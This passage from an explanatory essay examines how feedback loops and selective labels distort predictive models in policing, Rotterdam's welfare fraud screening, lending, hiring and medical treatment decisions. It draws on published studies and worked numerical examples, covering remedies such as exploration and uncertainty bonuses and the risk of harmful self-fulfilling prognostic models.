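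The comparison with analysts also limits what the result means, because the ethnic mix of arrests could be identical if the analysts and the algorithm both sent too many patrols to the same communities. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they lacked data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. A comparison of arrests can miss unequal patrols. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents.

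The Los Angeles algorithm lacked one part of the loop by design, because it used reported crimes rather than arrests to predict burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The doubling of arrests in the boxes therefore did not enter its data as arrests. A department that trained its model on arrests would have fed that doubling into its next maps.

### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's defense against the Oakland study rests on this choice of data. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company's Brian MacDonald said it did not predict drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, on Lum and Isaac's side, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland file included reports of drug crime as well as arrests, which made it similar to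 PredPol's usual inputs. This answers only part of the objection, because a drug sale usually leaves no victim to report it, whereas someone whose car is stolen has a reason to call the police regardless of where they patrol.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that a model misdirected patrols even though it learned only from victims' reports. When they trained the same model on every simulated crime, reported or not, it chose about the right number of hot spots in each district, which shows that uneven reporting caused the error.

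The people who lost out lived in both rich and poor districts. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the lowest reporting rate, and reporting was also below average in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums. Reporting rates also differ between crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2018 US survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A model trained on reports of all these crimes would give some more weight simply because victims report them more often.

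Akpinar and colleagues' simulation kept each district's reporting rate fixed, but policing may change those rates. They point to research in Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. In a system that relies on reports, such a loss of trust would make a neighborhood look safer and reduce its patrols.

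Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured how patrols affect the records in a real deployment, using data from an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. Officers there received PredPol boxes for every shift. On November 20, 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes behind the daytime map, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes the old way but didn't send them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers received before the change with boxes they would have received after it under the old method, adjusting for past crime and for overlap with the new map.

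Delivering a box to officers increased some types of recorded incidents and reduced others. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 0.5 in PredPol boxes. Serious property and violent crime fell by 2.9 per 1,000, or about 30%, with no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding boxes. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000, though the evidence for this is weaker.

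The gunshot calls were one of the model's inputs, so here a prediction did produce data that supported it. Jabri suggests that officers may have called in shots they heard, or that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby. These calls apparently depended on patrols, although Ensign and colleagues assumed in their urn model that residents' reports do not.

Serious crimes were also inputs, and their fall worked against the prediction. Adding the two estimates gives a net fall of about 2.3 recorded events per 1,000 boxes, which suggests that patrols lowered a box's future risk score more often than they raised it. This sum is rough because Jabri's measure of serious crime includes burglaries that the original map did not use, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in serious crime runs from almost nothing to 5.8. Still, it is evidence of an effect that the urn model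 omits and that Semsar and colleagues list as missing from their Baltimore simulation. If patrols prevent the crimes that the model counts, the loop tends to correct itself, and it may move officers away from places where they are preventing crime.

The boxes also moved enough to suggest that most squares did not become permanent targets. Over a little more than nine months, 1,924 squares appeared in the original set of boxes at least once. Nearly half appeared in fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% in more than 100. But this does not rule out a loop at a larger scale, because the boxes could move from street to street within the same few neighborhoods.

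A feedback loop that corrects its own crime predictions can still affect groups unequally. In the boxes that officers received, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people for it showed no clear change, and there was some evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. This jurisdiction's predictions did not use traffic incidents, which depend heavily on whether an officer is present and chooses to make a stop. A model trained on them would be much more prone to the kind of loop Lum and Isaac described.

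How much a patrol adds to the records also depends on what officers do there. Akpinar and colleagues mention a randomized trial in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests, while serious violent crime in the hot spots fell. Those patrols would have added almost nothing to the training data of a model built on arrests. Jabri's estimates describe the effect of giving officers a map, not of a given amount of patrolling, because Jabri had no data on where officers went.

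### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam

Welfare investigators can record a result every time they check someone, even when they find nothing. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, along with much of the training data, which the city released by mistake.

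Rotterdam's model used 315 variables, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It was trained on people the city had already investigated, each labeled as fraud or no fraud, with unintentional violations counted as fraud. This training data avoided the error of the hypothetical benefits office, which counted every unopened file as clean. Extra investigations of a group added clean cases as well as violations, so they did not by themselves make the group look riskier.

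That still left the question of how the city had picked people within each group. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of anonymous tips. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods, and tips are more often about women, the model will associate being a woman with fraud even if women and men break the rules equally often.

The city told Lighthouse Reports that the training data included people selected at random, through investigations of particular themes, and by the model's own scores. The city retrained the model every year, so the model's scores helped determine which cases later versions were trained on. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in the random sample.

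The model was probably too weak for the feedback loop to explain most of this gap. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that means about 31% of the people it picked had broken a rule, then no mixture of random cases and the model's picks could be 50% rule-breakers. Most of the excess would have to come from tips and themed investigations, or from the way the city assembled the data.

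The training data also included only 52 people under 27. A representative data set of the same size would have included about 880, since that age group made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and being young raised a person's score. In this case, acting on the predictions could have helped to correct an error, because investigating more young people would have supplied some of the missing cases.

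Rotterdam had a random sample and a record of investigations that found no violation, so it could have tested the model by comparing predicted and actual violations among randomly selected people, separately for young and old or for men and women. Lighthouse Reports could not do this, because the city withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds and the reporters did not know which cases were random. The city suspended the model in 2021, after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. It is not known whether yearly retraining had reduced or increased that bias.

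### Predictive policing in 2026

*What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026), a review by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes why police stopped using many of the best-known American systems. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. Smaller departments, such as the one in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little from the software that they did not already know. In a randomized trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, property crime did not fall meaningfully.

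Cities abandoned place-based prediction largely because they doubted its usefulness and fairness. None of the program closures R Street describes followed a measurement of feedback, and one of its examples counts against a strong feedback loop. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, by PredPol's renamed successor, Geolitica, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. If patrols had been generating new crime reports in the predicted areas, more of the predictions would have matched. But the match rate might also be low because officers ignored the predictions, in which case there was no loop to observe.

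For most deployments, nobody can reconstruct what officers did with the predictions. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports an analysis of more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions that found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods PredPol targeted and those it did not. These were real predictions, unlike those for Oakland. But Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* explains that the journalists could not establish whether officers had spent time in the predicted areas or whether any particular stop or arrest had resulted from a prediction. The few departments that answered either could not recall any such arrests or denied that there had been any.

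The evidence of self-confirmation is somewhat clearer for systems that predict which *people* will be involved in violence. Chicago's "heat list", which the city ended in 2019, drew on arrest data, according to Lum and Isaac. R Street reports that an evaluation of its first version found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested, but not less likely to be shot. If being listed led to arrests, and those arrests went into later scores, the list would have helped keep people on it. But the evaluation shows only an association between being listed and being arrested, since people on the list may have differed from others to begin with. Chicago's inspector general criticized the program for unreliable scores and for attaching consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

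SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, has since taken over Geolitica's clients and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. R Street also describes real-time crime centers and other tools that increasingly combine information about places with information about people. Combining several sources in one product makes it harder to tell whether a record led to a patrol or resulted from one.

Federal agencies have also begun to direct traffic stops. A 404 Media report, carried on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, describes secretive units in the US Border Patrol that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

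It is unclear whether the Border Patrol records stops that find nothing, or whether those results reach its analysts. Local officers make the stops, and if they report back only when they find drugs or cash, the units' files will contain only successes. Every driver in those files will match the pattern, because the pattern is why officers stopped them. Suppose the units flag 1,000 drivers and officers find something in 30 of the cars. If analysts see only the 30 seizures, they cannot tell that the other 970 searches found nothing and that the pattern is usually wrong. They also cannot tell whether the pattern is better than chance, which would require comparing the results for all 1,000 drivers with those for drivers the units did not flag.

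## Learning only from the people who were accepted

The Border Patrol's analysts could find out how often their pattern fails if someone recorded the searches that turned up nothing. Better records wouldn't help a bank find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, because the applicant never received the money. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes this situation, known as selective labels, in which only one of the two possible decisions produces an outcome. The same problem arises in hiring and in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would commit another offense before trial only if the judge grants bail.

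### Which errors survive

A lender who wrongly accepts an applicant will probably see a default and can learn from it. Wrongful refusals are much harder to correct because the lender doesn't see whether the applicant would have repaid.

Suppose a lender needs borrowers to repay 80% of its loans to break even, and sorts applicants into 200 types by occupation, region and so on. In 100 of these types the true repayment rate is 85%, and in the other 100 it is 75%. The lender makes 20 loans to each type. After that, it lends only to types whose observed repayment rate is at least 80%, and it updates that rate after every loan.

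| Average number of types | Good types refused | Bad types accepted |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 20 loans each | 17 | 41 |
| In the long run | 45 | 0 |

At first, most of the errors are wrongful acceptances. But the bad types that still receive loans keep defaulting, and eventually each one's record drops below 80% and the lender stops lending to it. The 17 good types that started with bad luck get no more loans, so their records can't improve. Another 28 good types lose access to loans later, after an unlucky run of defaults. By the end, every error is a wrongful refusal, yet the lender's books look excellent because borrowers repay 85% of its loans and every type it lends to is profitable.

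The problem in this example can arise without prejudice, but it is worse if the lender starts with a model that overstates one group's risk. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, point out that such a lender makes fewer loans to that group and so has less information about the group when training the next model.

### A group that shares no features with the rest

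The lender in the example judged each type only by its own record. Most models pool information across applicants, so data about accepted people might correct an error about refused ones. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that this correction can fail even when the starting data are a random sample.

In their example, a company pays a fixed cost *c* for each worker it hires. A worker brings in revenue that depends on their features, plus random noise. The company should hire exactly the applicants whose expected revenue is above *c*, and each wrong decision costs it the difference between that expected revenue and *c*. A "greedy" company refits its model after every round to all the workers it has hired so far, then hires anyone whose estimated revenue is above *c*.

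Now suppose that a tenth of applicants have identical features and share none of them with anyone else. (Mathematically, this group's feature vector is at right angles to all the others.) Other workers' results then carry no information about the group, so the model's estimate for it is the average of the group's past outcomes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the company has observed *n*′ members of the group, this estimate follows a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*′.

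Suppose the group's true expected revenue is *c* + τ, where τ is positive but no larger than 1/√*n*′. The company should hire everyone in the group, but Jiang and colleagues show that the estimate falls below *c* with a probability of at least 1/10. (The exact probability ranges from 16% to almost 50%, depending on τ.) When that happens, the greedy company rejects the whole group in the next round. It gets no new outcomes from the group, so the estimate never changes, and the company loses τ on every later applicant from the group. After *T* rounds, the expected loss is at least proportional to (*T* − *n*)τ, where *n* is the size of the starting sample.

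For example, suppose a worker costs $50,000 and members of the group bring in $52,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. With ten past hires from the group, the company has a 26% chance of seeing an average below $50,000. If 100 members of the group apply each year, that bad luck costs the company $200,000 a year indefinitely.

However, with 1,000 past hires from the group, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to about $316, and the theorem covers only groups worth at most $316 more than they cost. A large random sample therefore reduces the loss from the flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. The serious risk is to groups with few past hires, which can be well above the cutoff and still look bad by chance.

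### A lender whose borrowers would all repay

In that theorem, the estimate for the refused group stays wherever chance left it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which retraining makes the estimate worse, even without bad luck.

In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of applicants have the feature *x* = 1, and the rest have *x* = −1. The model has a single weight θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum *B*, and it predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)). The lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

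Suppose θ starts at 0.1. The model then gives the small group a 52.5% chance of repaying and everyone else 47.5%. The lender accepts only the small group, and all of them repay. It retrains the model on those borrowers by minimizing a standard measure of error, which for these data is log(1 + e^(−θ)). The error falls as θ rises, so the best fit is the largest weight allowed, *B*. If *B* is 5, the new model gives the small group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the other nine tenths 0.7%. The next round produces the same data and the same model, so this model is a stable point.

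If the lender could see what all the applicants would have done, the average error would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)),

which is smallest at θ = 0. Everyone would then have a predicted probability of 50%, and the lender would accept them all. The two models are as far apart as the range of θ permits, and any starting weight above zero leads to the wrong one.

In this example, the same mix of people applies in every round, and the lender's predictions don't affect whether an applicant would repay. Retraining on complete data settles at a stable point under conditions discussed later, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that missing outcomes can make retraining fail even when the predictions affect only who gets a loan.

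The model in the example is unusually rigid. It has no constant term, so it can raise its prediction for one group only by lowering it for the other. A model with a constant could fit the accepted borrowers just as well by predicting that everyone repays. The lender can't tell from the data which model is right, because the data include nobody from the refused group. Its beliefs about those people therefore depend on the form of the model it happened to choose.

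### Apple tasting

The simplest remedy is exploration, which means the lender accepts some of the people its model would refuse. Computer scientists have studied this under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that the name comes from a toy problem in which a worker in a packing plant tries to spot rotten apples by their appearance. The worker finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it instead of throwing it away.

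The classic treatment is by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*. Their method starts from any learning procedure that would work if it received feedback on every case, and turns some of its refusals into acceptances at random. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state the price. If the original procedure would make at most M₊ wrongful acceptances and M₋ wrongful refusals with full feedback, then over *T* cases the new one makes on average at most

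M₊ + 2√(*T* M₋)

mistakes.

The square root comes from a trade-off between bad loans and wrongful refusals. Suppose the lender accepts, with fixed probability *q*, each applicant it would otherwise refuse. Over *T* applicants, this leads to at most *qT* extra bad loans. Each error that causes wrongful refusals affects about 1/*q* applicants before a random acceptance exposes it, so M₋ such errors cause about M₋/*q* wrongful refusals. The sum of *qT* and M₋/*q* is smallest when *q* = √(M₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* M₋).

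With 10,000 applicants, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the lender would accept 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would make up to 200 extra bad loans and 200 wrongful refusals. Adding M₊ gives a limit of 410 mistakes, compared with 14 if the lender could see every outcome. With a million applicants, the limit rises to 4,010 but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of applicants.

The number of mistakes also depends on what the worker has to learn. If the worker knows that exactly one kind of apple is bad, they can taste everything until that kind turns up and make only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, they may have to taste many bad apples to find it. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough in both cases. Raman and colleagues prove that, when appearance fully determines quality, the number of mistakes under the best method either stays constant, grows with the square root of *T*,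 or grows in proportion to *T*. When quality is partly random, the number of mistakes beyond those made by the best fixed rule still grows roughly with the square root of *T*, provided the set of possible rules is simple enough to learn with full feedback.

A lender needs to randomize only among the applicants it would otherwise refuse, by accepting some of them by lottery. Rejecting good applicants at random would harm them, and the lender would learn nothing from it. In theory, even the lottery among refusals is optional, because *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a procedure without randomness can learn whatever a random one can, although sometimes with more mistakes.

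These guarantees cover the worst case, but random acceptance can be a poor choice in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study of spam filtering in which random acceptance did worse than a simple greedy filter. Many random trials go to cases that the model already predicts correctly.

### Giving uncertain cases a bonus

A more selective form of exploration favors applicants about whom the model has little information. Jiang and colleagues add a bonus to each applicant's estimate:

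estimate + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, and the matrix A summarizes the features of everyone accepted so far. The square root is large when few accepted people resemble the applicant, and ρ sets the weight of the bonus. For the isolated group in the theorem, the square root is 1/√*n*′, so the bonus is a multiple of the estimate's standard error.

In the $50,000 example, a bonus of 1.96 standard errors is worth about $6,200 after ten hires. The company would then refuse the group only if those ten workers had averaged less than about $43,800. The chance of this is about 0.5%, compared with 26% without the bonus. As the company hires more workers from the group, the bonus shrinks and the estimate approaches $52,000.

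A group that brings in only $48,000 would get the same bonus. If its observed average stayed near the true one, the company would keep hiring from it until it had hired about 96 people, and would lose roughly $172,000 on the last 86. The company can't tell in advance which of the two groups it has.

Jiang and colleagues prove that with a suitable bonus, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. They compare this with a company that accepts everyone during a trial period and then stops learning. Under their guarantees, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with the bonus and about 1,000 times as many with the trial period.

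They also tested greedy learning, random acceptance and the bonus on ten public data sets, with two types of model and two cutoffs. The bonus produced a smaller loss than greedy learning in 37 of the 40 comparisons. On a set of German credit records, with the cutoff at the median applicant, it reduced the loss by 34% with one type of model and 43% with the other, whereas random acceptance reduced it by 4% and 6%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of both methods, because the researchers chose the amount of exploration that turned out best, and a real lender would have to choose it beforehand.

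Wei worked out how long a lender should keep exploring in a simplified case where it can't tell applicants apart. A lender that values money now more than money later should start out lenient, become stricter as outcomes accumulate, and stop lending for good if the record gets bad enough. Only a lender that cares solely about its average return over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of acceptance. So even the best policy can leave some wrongful refusals in place, because at some point another test loan costs more than the lender expects to gain from the information.

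Banks may also be unable to afford heavy losses in the early years, however useful the data. Keswani and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of bad loans in every round and explore within that limit. Suppose a bank tolerates 10% bad loans, and 5% of its usual 1,000 loans go bad. If half of its exploratory loans would fail, it can add 125 of them before reaching the limit. On two public data sets, their method found more of the good applicants in every group, with only a small loss of overall performance.

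### Retraining on worst-case bounds

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to retrain without the missing outcomes. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment. The retraining then uses a smooth upper limit on the error that any probability in this range could produce. For accepted applicants, it uses their actual outcomes as usual.

In the example where everyone repays, a lender that knew nothing about the nine tenths of applicants it refused would have to allow for a repayment rate anywhere from 0 to 100% among them. With retraining, the predicted chance of repayment would then settle at 52.6% for the small group and 47.4% for everyone else. The lender would still refuse the majority, but the model would no longer predict that they were almost certain to default.

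A narrower range requires an assumption. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, with the probability changing by at most a set amount per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If that amount is 15 percentage points, the refused group in the example must repay at least 70% of the time, because it is two units away from borrowers who always repay. With that lower limit, the retrained model has θ = 0 and the lender accepts everyone. Any lower limit above about 11% would have been enough for the lender to accept everyone.

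The researchers tested the method in a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. The lender's decisions also changed people's credit scores. Of the methods compared, this one produced the model closest to one trained on complete outcomes. However, in the main simulation the method was given the true limit on how quickly repayment changes from one applicant to the next. A real lender with a fixed cutoff can't work out this limit from accepted borrowers alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. Worst-case bounds can therefore reduce how much a lender needs to explore, but the lender still needs some exploration to check the bounds.

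### 88,666 job applications

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) examined what exploration would have done at a real employer. It used 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

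The researchers trained two algorithms on the applicants whom recruiters had interviewed before 2018, then had each choose whom to interview from the roughly 40,000 who applied later. The first, a standard model, ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added an uncertainty bonus like the one above, with a weight of 1.96. Both retrained after every 100 applicants and filled as many interview slots as the recruiters had.

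| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways. They first looked only at applicants who were interviewed. In that group, people with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relationship to who was hired.

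The estimates in the table come from the second approach, inverse-probability weighting, which uses the outcomes of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. This works only if recruiters weren't acting on information that helps predict those outcomes but is missing from the data. That is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardized information as the researchers.

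The third approach tested that assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot talent that the data missed, the few applicants chosen by strict screeners should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who would get an interview only if they were assigned a lenient screener. Those with high scores from the bonus model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

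This is good evidence that the employer could have explored without much loss, but weaker evidence that exploration corrects errors over time. Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months, partly because the study also had selective labels. The researchers could add an applicant's outcome to an algorithm's data only if the recruiters had also chosen that person. In their example, an algorithm that wanted to interview 50 theater majors would learn from just five if the company had interviewed only five of them.

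To study how the models learn, they changed the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The bonus model learned the change quickly. The standard model took much longer but eventually learned it too, so the permanent exclusion in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues isn't inevitable when a model has many overlapping features.

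The outcome in all these comparisons also comes from records of whom the company's managers chose to hire and who accepted, so any bias in those choices would carry over into both algorithms. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

### Who pays for the information

When the number of interviews is fixed, each exploratory interview takes a slot from another applicant. In the hiring study, the White share of interviews was about the same under the bonus model as under the recruiters, while the Asian share fell from 57% to 43%. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63%, the White share fell to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share came to 14%. Asian applicants had received small bonuses because being Asian was common in the data. Once the model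 stopped using race, their education and work histories looked more unusual. The choice of features therefore partly determines who loses a slot, even though the algorithm isn't instructed to favor anyone.

When a test loan fails, the bank loses money, but the borrower may end up with a damaged credit record. A judge who released defendants to learn about them would put other people at risk, and those people would gain little from the improved predictions.

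The benefits are spread just as unevenly. An employer that hires an unproven worker pays for information that rival employers can use too. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that if this information is public and workers can't compensate firms for it, firms will hire too few inexperienced people. Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved their later employment, and a more detailed evaluation helped further. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

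Wrongful refusals are also left out of the decision-maker's calculation of losses. When calculating the best policy, Wei sets the loss from a refusal to zero because nobody observes what the refused person would have done, but notes that the person probably does lose something. A lender that follows such a policy weighs its own losses on test loans against its own future profits, so it will stop testing sooner than it would if it also counted the losses of the people it wrongly refused.

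## Predictions that change the outcome: treatment decisions in medicine

When a hospital withholds a treatment, it still records whether the patient recovers or dies, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant has no repayment to record. The hospital's record is accurate, but like the record of a borrower who defaults at a higher interest rate, it doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. If the treatment works, withholding it causes some of the deaths that the hospital then counts as evidence that such patients were too sick to save.

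Doctors often treat high-risk patients more aggressively, which tends to prevent the predicted outcome. But when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may reserve it for those with the best prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manchester score, which is meant to help doctors avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook.

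*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood outside the body. Because ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, a hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses them ECMO from 2020 to 2025, and they die. After retraining on data from those years, the model predicts 0% survival, and the hospital keeps excluding such patients until 2030.

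In this scenario, a patient who missed the cutoff by one percentage point later appears to have no chance. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to raise survival above 10%, but the hospital couldn't tell because it would have treated no transplant patients with it. The rule also rests on the assumption that patients with the highest risk benefit least from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that this may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but a stem-cell transplant patient might benefit from ECMO despite a high risk of death.

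### Taking radiotherapy from the wrong patients

The main example in van Amsterdam and colleagues, also hypothetical, depends on this difference between risk and benefit. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a medical center wants to give less of it to people with end-stage cancer. It decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

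Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. Survival with a slow-growing tumor is 60% with or without radiotherapy. With a fast-growing tumor, radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40%. The center used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learned survival rates of 60% and 40%. The center now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

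| | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 patients | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart, is here the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. For a model that makes only two different predictions, this equals the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of nonsurvivors who had the lower one. When the center treated everyone, both shares were 60%, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumors (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones (67%). The AUC rose to 0.71, even though 20 more patients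 died.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it harmful if some group of patients can expect a worse outcome than under the previous policy. The first definition is broad, since it includes a model that changes nothing and one that improves the outcomes of the patients it favors. The dangerous models are those that meet both definitions.

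Suppose a model divides patients into two groups by prognosis, and doctors treat only the group with the better prognosis. If the treatment never makes either group worse, the model's AUC provably cannot fall, however good or bad the model was to begin with. A high AUC on past data, including data from other hospitals, therefore doesn't rule out a policy that harms patients.

The result would also hold if the sickest patients hadn't benefited most. If radiotherapy had added 20 percentage points to survival in both groups, every number in the table would be the same, because patients with slow-growing tumors still receive the treatment. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects weren't extreme and benefit didn't differ much between patients. For some of these models, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

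Their definition of harm counts only the outcome that the model predicts. In the example, about 80 of the 100 patients who lost radiotherapy avoided its side effects, and their six-month survival did not change. Someone might think this a fair exchange for 20 early deaths, but the center did not knowingly make that exchange, because it believed the treatment would do these patients little good.

### Working out harm from a change in AUC

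In this simple setting, a hospital can use the change in a model's AUC to infer whether the model did harm, if the hospital also knows what the model predicts and which patients doctors treated before.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
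| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, so either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other has become worse. The earlier policy shows which. In the radiotherapy example, everyone used to get treatment and patients with slow-growing tumors still do, so the AUC must have risen because patients with fast-growing tumors did worse.

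This reasoning works only if the model divides patients into just two groups by a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The mix of patients must also stay the same, because a change in who comes to the hospital can shift the AUC by itself. In practice, doctors usually treated some patients and not others, often with the prognosis already in mind, so no row of the table would describe their earlier policy.

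The table can give the wrong answer with just three groups of patients. Suppose a model predicts 70% survival for 10 patients, 60% for 100 and 30% for another 100, and these predictions are correct while everyone is treated. The hospital then treats only the first 10. Survival falls to 30% in the middle group and 28% in the lowest, which means 32 more deaths. Yet this counts as a benefit under the first row of the table, because the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.55 when the model can no longer separate the two large groups.

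van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated features and policies to future work. They suggest the table only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation. To evaluate a new model, they would prefer a cluster-randomized trial, in which chance decides which caregivers get to use it.

### Good models that look worse

The last row of the table includes models that seem to fail because doctors use them to prevent the outcomes they predict. Suppose 100 people at high risk each have a 40% chance of a heart attack, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. Nobody takes a preventive drug at first, and the model's AUC is 0.70. Doctors then prescribe the drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, which cuts the high-risk group's rate to 15%. The number of heart attacks falls from 50 to 25, and the AUC falls to 0.56.

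A better drug would make the model look even worse. If the drug cut the rate in the high-risk group to 5%, that group would have fewer heart attacks than the low-risk group, and the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than chance. Balcarcel and colleagues observe that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest accuracy afterward. They give the example of a warning system for septic shock. When doctors prevent the drop in blood pressure that the system predicted, its correct warning looks like a false alarm, so a hospital that judged the system by its accuracy might switch it off.

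van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest looking again at disappointing evaluations with this in mind, including one from 2021 of a widely used sepsis model. That is a possibility to check rather than an excuse, because a model can also lose accuracy by transferring badly to new patients. One useful piece of evidence is how often doctors acted on the warnings. If they mostly ignored them, successful treatment can't explain many false alarms.

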